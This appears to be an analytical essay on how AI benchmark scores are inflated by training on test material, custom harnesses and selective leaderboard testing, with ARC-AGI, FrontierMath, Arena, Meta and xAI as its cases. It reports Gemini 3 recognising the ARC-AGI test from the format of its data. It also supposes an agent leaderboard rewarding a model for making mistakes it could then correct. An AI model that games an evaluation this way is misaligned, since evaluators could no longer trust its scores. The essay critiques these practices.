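Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, for example by filling every enclosed shape with one colour. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or specialist knowledge. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%.

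Language models did badly on these puzzles for years, and OpenAI's GPT-4o reached just 5% in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that in December 2024 a preview of o3 scored 75.7% on the 100 semi-private puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI disclosed that it had trained the model on 75% of the public training set.

Critics thought that training o3 on ARC-AGI puzzles undermined its result. *OpenAI's o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning* quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who objected that a solver should not need much specific training on the domain. She proposed testing whether such models could handle variants of the puzzles, or the same concepts in other settings. OpenAI staff replied that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of o3's training data. François Chollet,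 who created the benchmark, pointed out that its training set is meant to be used for training.

OpenAI did nothing wrong by the usual convention. Mitchell's objection is still reasonable because ARC-AGI is supposed to measure how well a system adapts to unfamiliar tasks, and practice makes them more familiar. Earlier models had also been scored without such training, so the comparison with GPT-4o was uneven.

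The best way to settle the dispute would have been to test the same model without the ARC training, which ARC Prize had not done when it announced the result. The nearest substitute is the o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025, which OpenAI said it had not directly trained on ARC-AGI. It scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). The released o3 was also a different model, with less computation available and extra tuning for chat, so the 23-point drop from the preview's lower score does not isolate the effect of ARC training. Comparing its 53% with GPT-4o's 5% is more informative. Most of that advance did not require direct training on the puzzles, though the model had probably seen some of them in text from the web.

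The preview also showed little sign of having memorised public puzzles. At the lower level of computation, it scored 82.8% on 400 public evaluation puzzles, 7 points more than on the semi-private ones. That difference has a standard error of nearly 5 points, and ARC Prize says the public puzzles are easier.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format of the first version but made the rules harder. People need about 300 seconds to solve each puzzle, compared with 30 in the first version. The released version of o3 scored 2.9%, so familiarity with coloured grids was not enough to solve harder puzzles of the same kind.

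Later models did solve them. The table follows the scores on ARC-AGI-2 and on its successor, ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small video games.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 2.9% | – |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
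| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

Most of these figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and its accompanying reports. The 70.3% is ARC Prize's figure as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

### A model that knew the colours

ARC Prize itself suspects that practice on the format explains part of the rise in scores on the first two versions. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the grids as arrays of digits and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor any colours. The model nevertheless wrote "Target is Green (3)" and "Pattern is Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching the colours that ARC-AGI's software assigns to those digits.

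The pairing of digits and colours is arbitrary, so Gemini 3 must have learned it from material about ARC-AGI and recognised the test from the format of the data. That material could have been thousands of practice puzzles, or just public code and blog posts that explain the colours. Like a recited canary string, the remark is evidence of exposure to the benchmark but not of how much the exposure helped. ARC Prize (2025) believes that labs' models are overfitting to the first two versions, but it does not know whether the labs intend this or how much it adds to the models' scores.

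The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes how a lab could train for the benchmark without seeing any of the withheld puzzles. The lab would ask a model to invent new puzzles in the same style and solve them. A program would check the solutions, and the lab would train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, then repeat the process. After millions of puzzles, the model would have seen most of the rules a person might think of. Keeping the test private offers little protection against this if the private puzzles come from the same distribution as the public ones.

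Such training is benchmark targeting, but it can still teach something useful. A model that has learned to infer a million different rules, each from three examples, has acquired a skill, though possibly one that works only on coloured grids. Mitchell's proposed tests in other domains would help to show whether the skill extends beyond them. ARC Prize took a similar approach by changing the task altogether.

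### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can take a handful of actions, such as pressing a direction key or clicking a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The benchmark has 25 public games, 55 semi-private and 55 private, and its makers deliberately gave the withheld games different mechanics from the public ones.

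The score rewards learning quickly. For each level that the model completes, it is

(human's number of actions / model's number of actions)²,

where the human figure is roughly that of the median tester who finished the level. A model that needs twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the person, and later levels count for more. ARC Prize describes the games as 100% solvable by humans, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. By OpenAI's estimate, the average tester would score 48%.

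*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting. Task-specific overfitting occurs when a developer prepares a system for particular public games. Domain-specific overfitting occurs when a developer prepares it for games of this type in general, by training on synthetic lookalikes or writing suitable strategies into the harness. ARC Prize demonstrated task-specific overfitting by releasing a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. For this reason, it excludes scores on the public games from its official leaderboard.

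In an early experiment, ARC Prize hired researchers to build specialised harnesses around three of the public games, then tested them on the rest. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on its own and 97.1% with a harness from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The model could evidently read the screen and play well when the harness supplied a suitable strategy, but the strategy did not work in every game.

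ARC Prize therefore tested all models with the same minimal harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that this harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so the model could see its earlier moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Since one screen has 4,096 cells, the record could hold at most about 42 screens, and a long game takes many more moves than that.

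OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other, called compaction, summarises the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

Chollet rejected harnesses that were custom-made for the benchmark or contained knowledge of its format, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepted general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report them along with the cost. This seems the right way to judge whether tuning is unfair. A memory setting contains no hints about the games, and it also helps people who use the model through OpenAI's products.

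ARC Prize now reports two scores. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The "Provider Adapter" harness uses the memory features that each company designed for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results of both at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
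| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The score varies by 45 points without the adapter, depending on how much the model reasons, but hardly changes with it. Without the adapter, a model that reasons a little does worse than one that does not reason. Plausibly, this is because the standard harness mainly tests how well a model writes notes to itself, so a model that reasons privately and then loses that reasoning may do worse than one that does all its thinking in the notes.

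Both of GPT-6.2 Astra's scores are therefore real results for the same model on the same withheld games, despite the 30-point gap between them. Comparing one model's adapted score with another's standard score, however, is misleading. From GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, the apparent gain is 92 points in two months. The gain is 55 points with the standard harness for both models and about 62 with OpenAI's memory settings for both, although GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with those settings comes from the public games.

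The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. On the standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%. On ARC Prize's results page, which shows the higher scores, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 100% to Fable 5.2's 97.7%.

The harness also does not explain why models improved so much on either set-up. Labs may have trained on games like the 25 public ones, since suppliers sell lookalike tasks for many benchmarks. No lab appears to have said whether it did so for ARC-AGI-3. The strongest evidence against the view that such training fully explains the improvement is that the withheld games' mechanics overlap little with those of the public games. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it was not finding solutions by trying everything. Models from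 Google and Anthropic have also passed 97%.

Further down the table, two models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 differ widely on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3, while Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% and 2.6%. This gap would be expected if some developers had trained their models heavily on grid puzzles without improving their wider ability to learn rules. It could also arise if a smaller model loses track during long games, or if the two models ran on different harnesses, which the results page does not specify. Whatever the cause, a high ARC-AGI-2 score alone is poor evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar game.

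ARC Prize also tracks the difference between public and semi-private scores, and regards a narrowing gap as a warning that the semi-private tasks have leaked. This check requires a reliable estimate of how the two sets differ in difficulty. For ARC-AGI-3, the original paper describes the public games as easier, but the current testing policy describes them as harder. Until ARC Prize explains the change, the gap on this version is hard to interpret.

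### FrontierMath and OpenAI's access to it

All labs have the same access to ARC-AGI's questions, but one lab has far more access to FrontierMath's than its rivals do. Epoch AI built FrontierMath from unpublished problems by professional mathematicians, in tiers of increasing difficulty. The 50 problems in Tier 4 are research-level and can take experts weeks.

OpenAI commissioned and owns FrontierMath's 300 core problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI can see all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of about 50. Epoch AI may test any company's model but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

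Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its sponsor, because their contract required OpenAI's consent to do so. OpenAI consented shortly before it announced o3 in December, with a record score on the benchmark. Epoch AI then acknowledged the funding, but explained OpenAI's access to the problems only later, after complaints. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch AI has apologised and promised to disclose such arrangements from the start.

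Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Outsiders cannot verify that OpenAI has kept this agreement. A company that promises not to train on problems can also still use them to compare checkpoints or training methods, as often as it likes if it has both the questions and the answers. OpenAI staff denied that FrontierMath had guided the development of o3 or its predecessor o1, but OpenAI could still use the benchmark that way, an option its competitors did not have.

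The first independent results did not settle the matter. OpenAI had announced a score of about 25% for o3, and Epoch AI's own tests in 2025 gave a lower figure. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computation, and notes that OpenAI had tested an earlier set of 180 problems rather than the later 290. Because the test set-ups differed, the gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers.

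The holdout set allows a better test, because the same model attempts both kinds of problem under the same conditions. By the time of GPT-5.4, OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of the 290 problems in Tiers 1 to 3. In Tier 4 it had 28 of the 48 problems that Epoch AI uses for scoring, with their solutions, and had never seen the other 20. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports how the Pro version of the model did:

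| Problems | Solutions available to OpenAI | Solutions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

In the lower tiers, the model scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, but in Tier 4 it did much better on those OpenAI had never seen. Neither difference is statistically significant. The 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so a modest benefit from access, such as a few points gained by choosing among checkpoints, could easily go undetected.

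Wholesale training on the solutions could not explain OpenAI's FrontierMath scores. Baidu's ERNIE answered more than 90% of the GSM8K questions that it could recite, whereas GPT-5.4 Pro failed almost half of the FrontierMath problems whose solutions OpenAI owned. Rivals' results are also evidence against leakage as a major cause. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* notes that when GPT-5 Pro set a Tier 4 record of 13%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was only one problem behind. Google had no access to the problems.

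Scores on Tier 4 then rose quickly from a best of about 5% at its launch in July 2025. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. On a test of 40 to 50 problems, that means failing about one. If the revised tier still has a similar share of held-out problems, the model must have solved nearly all of those too, so access to the other problems cannot have made much difference.

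Practice on similar problems is harder to rule out. OpenAI has had hundreds of examples of the style, and any lab can hire mathematicians to write more. FrontierMath also grades only the final answer, so a model can sometimes earn credit by spotting a pattern or guessing well, without the proof a mathematician would want.

### Open problems as a check on the scores

Nobody has the answers to unsolved mathematics problems, including the people who set them as a test, so no developer can have trained on the solutions. When a problem requires a proof, a lucky guess at the final answer earns no credit.

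AI has now solved many such problems. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding question about networks. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), by djbinder, a writer on the forum LessWrong, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four. Because the ranking is based on mentions, the 32 are not merely a selection of problems that suited AI.

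These proofs make it very hard to argue that the rise in FrontierMath scores came mainly from leaked solutions or familiarity with the format. Practice on problems with short, checkable answers may have helped to build the skill, but models can evidently use it on questions that no benchmark contained.

The proofs are less useful for judging individual scores. Labs often work on open problems with unreleased models and far more computation than a benchmark run allows, and they need only one success among many attempts. Solving an open problem therefore shows what a lab's best system can do at least once, whereas a benchmark score is an average for a particular model. It is also weak evidence of other abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol settled a famous conjecture in the same summer that it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although the low score was partly due to a harness that made the model lose track of its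 plans.

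## Leaderboards based on human votes: Meta and xAI

ARC-AGI and FrontierMath depend on keeping questions secret, but Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, has no fixed questions. A visitor to its website types any prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply or declares a tie. The leaderboard later became LMArena and then Arena. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wrote that billions of dollars of investment had come to depend on its scores.

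Arena has no answer key to leak, because nobody writes correct answers to visitors' prompts. A developer can still raise its rank without making its model better in general. It can train the model to please Arena's voters, which is benchmark targeting, or enter many versions and keep the one with the best score. Outsiders can also rig the votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which users worked out which model had written a reply and deliberately voted for it, at low cost. Arena limits this with bot checks and a cap on votes from each IP address.

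### How votes become a rating

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sports rankings. It gives each model a positive strength, π, and assumes that

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B).

Software then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. Two models that have never met can still be compared through opponents they share. Arena converts the strengths to a scale like the one used in chess, on which

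P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A model rated 100 points above another should win 64% of their battles, leaving ties aside. A 17-point lead means winning 52%, so telling closely rated models apart takes many votes. With n votes against evenly matched opponents, the win rate has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Near 50%, each percentage point corresponds to about 7 rating points. The rating therefore has a standard error of roughly 6 points after 3,000 votes and 11 points after 1,000.

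Style affects which answers people vote for. Willison mentions that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival leaderboard, also found strong preferences for certain lengths and formatting. Arena can correct for a bias by adding a term to its rating formula, but only if somebody has thought to measure the feature involved. If voters favour longer replies, for example, the calculation estimates how much an extra hundred words helps and removes that advantage from the rating. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the platform added two such corrections in May 2026 for votes from a new kind of battle, after finding that voters favoured the reply on the left and models from the same company as the earlier replies in the conversation.

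### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4, a family of models with public weights, in April 2025. A version of one of them, Maverick, ranked second on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. That version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was different from the Maverick that people could download. Users soon noticed that the downloadable model lacked the expressive, emoji-filled replies they had seen on Arena.

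Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had labelled this one as experimental. However, Meta had not said that the result did not apply to the freely available model. When asked, the company replied that this version was optimised for chat and that it experimented with many versions.

Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could judge the replies themselves. Arena said Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised "to optimize for human preference", in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Arena then tested the public Maverick, which came 32nd. The older models that beat it included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AiNews.

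The case is a clear example of benchmark targeting because Meta acknowledged the tuning and there were no test answers to train on. It also gives a rough idea of how far tuning for voters can raise a model's ranking, though Meta has not explained every difference between the two versions. Making a chatbot more pleasant to talk to is a legitimate goal, but people who chose Maverick for its ranking did not get the experimental version that voters preferred.

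Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at Meta, denied that the company had trained Llama 4 on test sets. Even if his denial is true, the Arena result is no less misleading, because he addressed only test-set exposure.

In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". If one version of a model is best at conversation and another at mathematics, a company can advertise both scores even though no single model achieves both. LeCun's account is compatible with Al-Dahle's because it describes choosing among models, not training on test questions.

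LeCun was a senior insider, so his statement is stronger evidence than a rival's suspicion. He was also leaving to start his own company, and The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* describes the interview as grim about Meta's AI operation. The published quotations do not identify the other benchmarks or the models used for them. LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was very upset and lost confidence in everyone involved.

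### Choosing the best of 27 variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, released at the end of April 2025, revealed how many models Meta had been testing. Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked for Cohere, combined records of about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. They disclosed that they began the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models unusually rarely.

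Arena lets developers test unreleased models under code names. To find these models, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 models to Meta, all from March, just before the release of Llama 4. Google had 10 and Amazon 7, according to The Decoder. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. These counts are estimates because models sometimes misidentify their maker, but Arena did not dispute the figure of 27 in its published reply.

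When a lab tests many equally good variants, part of the highest rating comes from luck in which voters and opponents that variant got. The same is true of choosing among checkpoints. The table shows how far the highest rating is expected to exceed the variant's true rating, assuming independent, normally distributed errors.

| Equally good variants | Excess in standard errors | After 3,000 votes each | After 1,000 votes each |
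|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 | 4 points | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.5 | 10 points | 17 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 13 points | 22 points |
| 50 | 2.2 | 14 points | 25 points |

A developer that tests 27 equally good variants can expect the top score to be about two standard errors too high. That would be enough to overtake close rivals, but nowhere near enough to lift a model from 32nd to second.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. Singh and colleagues' simulation produced a much larger effect, about 50 points for 20 variants, mainly because its variants differed in true strength by an amount the researchers had chosen. LMArena was right to object that the result depends on this choice and is not a measurement of Arena. But real variants also differ in strength, so LMArena's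 estimate leaves out part of what a developer can gain by testing them.

In a small experiment, Cohere submitted two identical copies of its Aya-Vision-8B model to the live leaderboard without telling LMArena that they were the same. They scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals overlapped. Identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But this does not answer the criticism, because a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from such chance differences.

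Cohere also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. If the published margins are 95% intervals, luck alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. Each version had been slightly better on different benchmarks, and both were candidates for release, so it is plausible that Arena's voters really preferred one of them.

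### Why new votes solve only part of the problem

LMArena's main defence is that votes keep arriving after a model's release, so the effect of a lucky start shrinks towards zero. This is true of luck, but how fast the effect shrinks depends on whether the old votes still count. Suppose a lab chose a model because of a rating that was 13 points too high after 3,000 votes. If those votes still count, 2,000 new ones reduce the error to about 8 points (13 × 3,000/5,000), and 27,000 reduce it to about 1 point.

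Discarding the votes that guided the choice removes the error immediately. Arena has recalculated ratings from recent votes at least once, in July 2026, when it limited Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards. Arena gave no reason in its changelog.

New votes do not remove real differences in how much Arena's users like each variant. If the true ratings of 27 variants had a standard deviation of 15 points and each variant received 3,000 votes, the highest measured rating would be about 33 points above the average variant's true rating. Only about 5 of these points would come from luck, and the other 28 would remain however many people voted.

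LMArena considers this a benefit because the tests help developers find their best models. That is reasonable if Arena's users want the same things as everyone else. Singh and colleagues doubt that they do, because the site attracts many developers and limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes long documents. In a released sample of 33,000 Arena conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. The variant that won the most votes might be of no use to a company buying a model to summarise contracts.

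Arena also answered that it published a score only for the model a developer released publicly. This disappointed Willison, because a developer can still test dozens of models, release whichever scores highest, and keep the other scores private. The rule should prevent a company from advertising one model's score and releasing another, but it had not done so with Maverick. Nobody outside Meta knows whether the company used Arena scores to pick its experimental model from the 27.

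Willison asked Arena to publish how many variants a developer had tested and how each one scored. This would let readers tell a lucky outlier from a family of models that all did well. Singh and colleagues recommended the same disclosure, along with a cap on variants, for instance three at a time.

### Training on Arena's prompts

A developer that tests more models also learns more about what Arena's users ask, because a company that runs a model on its own servers sees every prompt Arena sends to that model. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together had received 8.9%.

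These shares depend partly on how often Arena shows each model. On its busiest day, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from the start-up Reka. LMArena says it shows the best models more often because users enjoy the site more that way. Private variants also add to a developer's share. Cohere collected 5.9% of prompts with one variant and 19.4% with three.

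Old prompts are useful to developers because some recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. Having old prompts is the closest thing on Arena to test-set exposure, but there is no answer key, so developers still have to work out which replies voters would like. They can learn this from the votes, for example by training a reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies people will prefer.

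To find out how much such data can help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples from Arena. They tested the models on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as the judge and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the opponent.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
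|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms. On Arena's rating scale, the same change against one opponent would be worth about 200 points, far more than the gain from luck when choosing among 27 variants. Scores on MMLU fell slightly.

LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of prompts scored by an AI judge, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain 112% on Arena itself. Singh and colleagues had relied on a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena rankings. That correlation describes existing models and could weaken for a model trained on data that suits one of the tests, as Goodhart's law would predict. The experiment shows that training on Arena data can greatly improve results on Arena-like prompts, but the effect on real votes remains uncertain.

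A leading lab probably benefits less than Cohere's test model did. OpenAI and Google have many conversations from their own products and may learn little more from Arena's. MMLU is also a weak test of whether the improvement was specific to Arena, because a model can get better at answering open-ended requests without getting better at multiple-choice questions. A second group of voters, on another site, would have been a better check.

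Singh and colleagues think developers probably use Arena data to improve their rankings, but they did not observe any of the large labs doing so. Arena has no rule against this practice. LMArena's May 2025 policy offered data to developers "who wish to improve their models", including up to 20% of the votes from tests of their unreleased models. Arena therefore helps developers steer their training and also publishes the scores the public uses to judge the resulting models.

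### Corrections and new rules

LMArena said it was working with the researchers to amend several claims. Some of the disagreement was over which models count as open. LMArena objected that the study put open models' share of the leaderboard at 8.8%, when LMArena's own figure was 40.9%. The smaller figure left out models such as Llama, whose weights are public but whose training data is not. One version of the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for these open-weight models, for a total of 38.6%, which is close to LMArena's figure.

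That version also includes the confidence intervals that LMArena said were missing from the experiment with identical models. The simulation claim seems to have been only partly changed. The main text says that 20 variants add about 50 points, but a summary box still says that 10 variants add about 100. The NeurIPS 2025 abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps the 27 variants and the data shares but no longer names Meta, Google or OpenAI.

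LMArena responded to the charge of favouritism by saying that any developer could test as many variants as its systems had room for. It said it had helped Cohere with nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as it had for xAI or OpenAI. It also pointed to its policy on unreleased models, public since March 2024. But it promised to say explicitly in future that everyone could test several variants, which suggests the earlier policy was unclear on this. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic labs.

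Arena has since changed its rules several times:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | Explicit permission for every developer to test several variants; scores marked "provisional" until 2,000 new votes arrive if a developer tested more than ten in parallel |
| June 2025 | A public list of models retired from battles |
| September 2025 | Scores marked "preliminary" after any anonymous testing, until enough new votes arrive |
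| By April 2026 | Developers of models listed before their official release must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical; Arena removes the score if it is not |

The last rule, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses what happened with Maverick, but developers may still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw the ones they dislike. A later version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also allows this.

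Two other changes make selection harder to assess. Under the May 2025 policy, public models were tested for 3,000 votes unless their ranking became clear sooner. The April 2026 policy requires at least 1,000, though according to the policy the number is typically higher. With 1,000 votes, the best of 27 variants would gain an expected 22 points from luck, compared with 13 with 3,000 votes. The earlier policy also included a promise to publish all the votes behind the leaderboard from July 2025, but the later one mentions only releasing a fraction of the data.

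### xAI's contractors and WebDev Arena

Ratings can show that a developer's choices would have raised its score, but they seldom show what the developer intended. In July 2025, Business Insider reported on documents that stated the intention of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. xAI was using contractors to raise its Grok model's rank on WebDev Arena, where users ask for a web page or small application and vote between two results. The contractors, who worked through Scale AI's Outlier platform, were told to "hillclimb" the ranking, with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model to beat. xAI does not appear to have responded publicly.

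The xAI documents are some of the most direct evidence that a named frontier lab made a public leaderboard a training goal. They specify the leaderboard, the rival and the desired result, whereas Meta admitted only to tuning Maverick for conversation in general. The documents do not show how much the work raised Grok's rating, or whether the ranking mattered as much to xAI's own engineers as the contractors' instructions suggest.

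The targeting may also have helped xAI's customers. To win votes on WebDev Arena, a model has to produce web pages that work and that people like, and programmers who use Grok want the same thing. But contractors may concentrate on what a voter notices in the first minute, such as attractive colours and animation, and neglect code that another programmer will have to maintain. Similarly, METR found that maintainers rejected many fixes on SWE-bench Verified that had passed the automatic tests.

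No case from 2026 appears to be as well documented as these two, but Arena's changelog shows developers repeatedly returning with new versions. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Arena added five dated versions of "amazon-nova-experimental-chat" to its main text leaderboard. Between early November and mid-January, it added three dated previews of Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and then a further version. A developer could use such a series to tune a model to Arena's voters, but frequent releases are also a normal part of development. Unlike Meta's 27 private variants, these versions appeared on the public leaderboard.

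In June 2026, Arena introduced a leaderboard for agents that relies less on votes. It ranks models by signs of success or failure in real work, such as whether users download the resulting files or have to repeat a request. Its steerability measure initially checked whether a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out, so a model had more chances to earn credit if it made more mistakes, and earned none if it got everything right the first time. In September, Arena changed the measure to count every reply it could judge. There is no sign that any developer had exploited the flaw, but training a model to maximise the original score could have rewarded it for making mistakes it could then correct.

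## Experiments that train on benchmark material deliberately

Outsiders do not know what a commercial model trained on, so they cannot measure how much the kind of practice xAI paid for raises its score. Researchers therefore train two copies of a model themselves, one with benchmark material and one without, and compare the scores.

### Test questions in pre-training

In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) put test questions into pre-training data. They took four small base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 3 (1 and 4 billion), and trained each on another 25 billion tokens of web text, code and mathematics. For one version of each model, they scattered five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test sets through the first 2 billion tokens.

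In the plotted run of the larger Qwen model, the contaminated copy's scores jumped when it was trained on the test questions. The advantage then faded over the remaining 23 billion tokens. By the end, the contaminated base models scored about the same as the clean ones, so the leak would have looked harmless at that point.

Kocyigit and Yildirim then post-trained both copies on the benchmarks' official training splits, using supervised fine-tuning for some and reinforcement learning for others. This stage contained no leaked questions, yet the contaminated copies again scored higher, by more than 2 points in almost every comparison and by as much as 4 for the smallest Qwen model. Further pre-training had evidently hidden the effect of the leaked questions, and training on similar questions brought it back.

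To check whether the contaminated models had simply learned more mathematics and programming from the extra material, the researchers also tested them on GSMPlus, which consists of altered GSM8K problems, and on HumanEval. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models led only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also led on the other tests, but by less than on the leaked ones. In mathematics, as model size increased, the advantage became more specific to the leaked test with supervised fine-tuning and less specific to it with reinforcement learning.

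In the second result, the leads on GSMPlus could still come partly from memorization, because a model that has memorized a GSM8K problem may find it easier to solve an altered version. HumanEval is a better check, but only the larger models gave usable results on coding. The leads are also small. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so for two models that each solve about half of them, the difference in scores has a standard error of about 1.9 points. No single lead of 2 to 4 points is convincing by itself, though it helps that almost all the differences are in the same direction. The original Qwen and Gemma models may also have been trained on GSM8K already. In that case, the "clean" copies had been trained on it too, and the experiment would understate the effect of a leak.

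*Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English-French models, describes training on much more benchmark material. In the last stage of training an 8-billion-parameter model, the developers made benchmark test material up to 75% of the data. The model's average score rose to about the level of leading models, a smaller gain than the developers had expected. With still more test material, the model memorised it. A contaminated model's scores may therefore not be suspiciously high.

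### Test questions in post-training

In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) leaked questions into training at a later stage. They used six mathematics and science benchmarks, including GPQA and the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They leaked a random half of the questions in each benchmark and kept the other half out of training.

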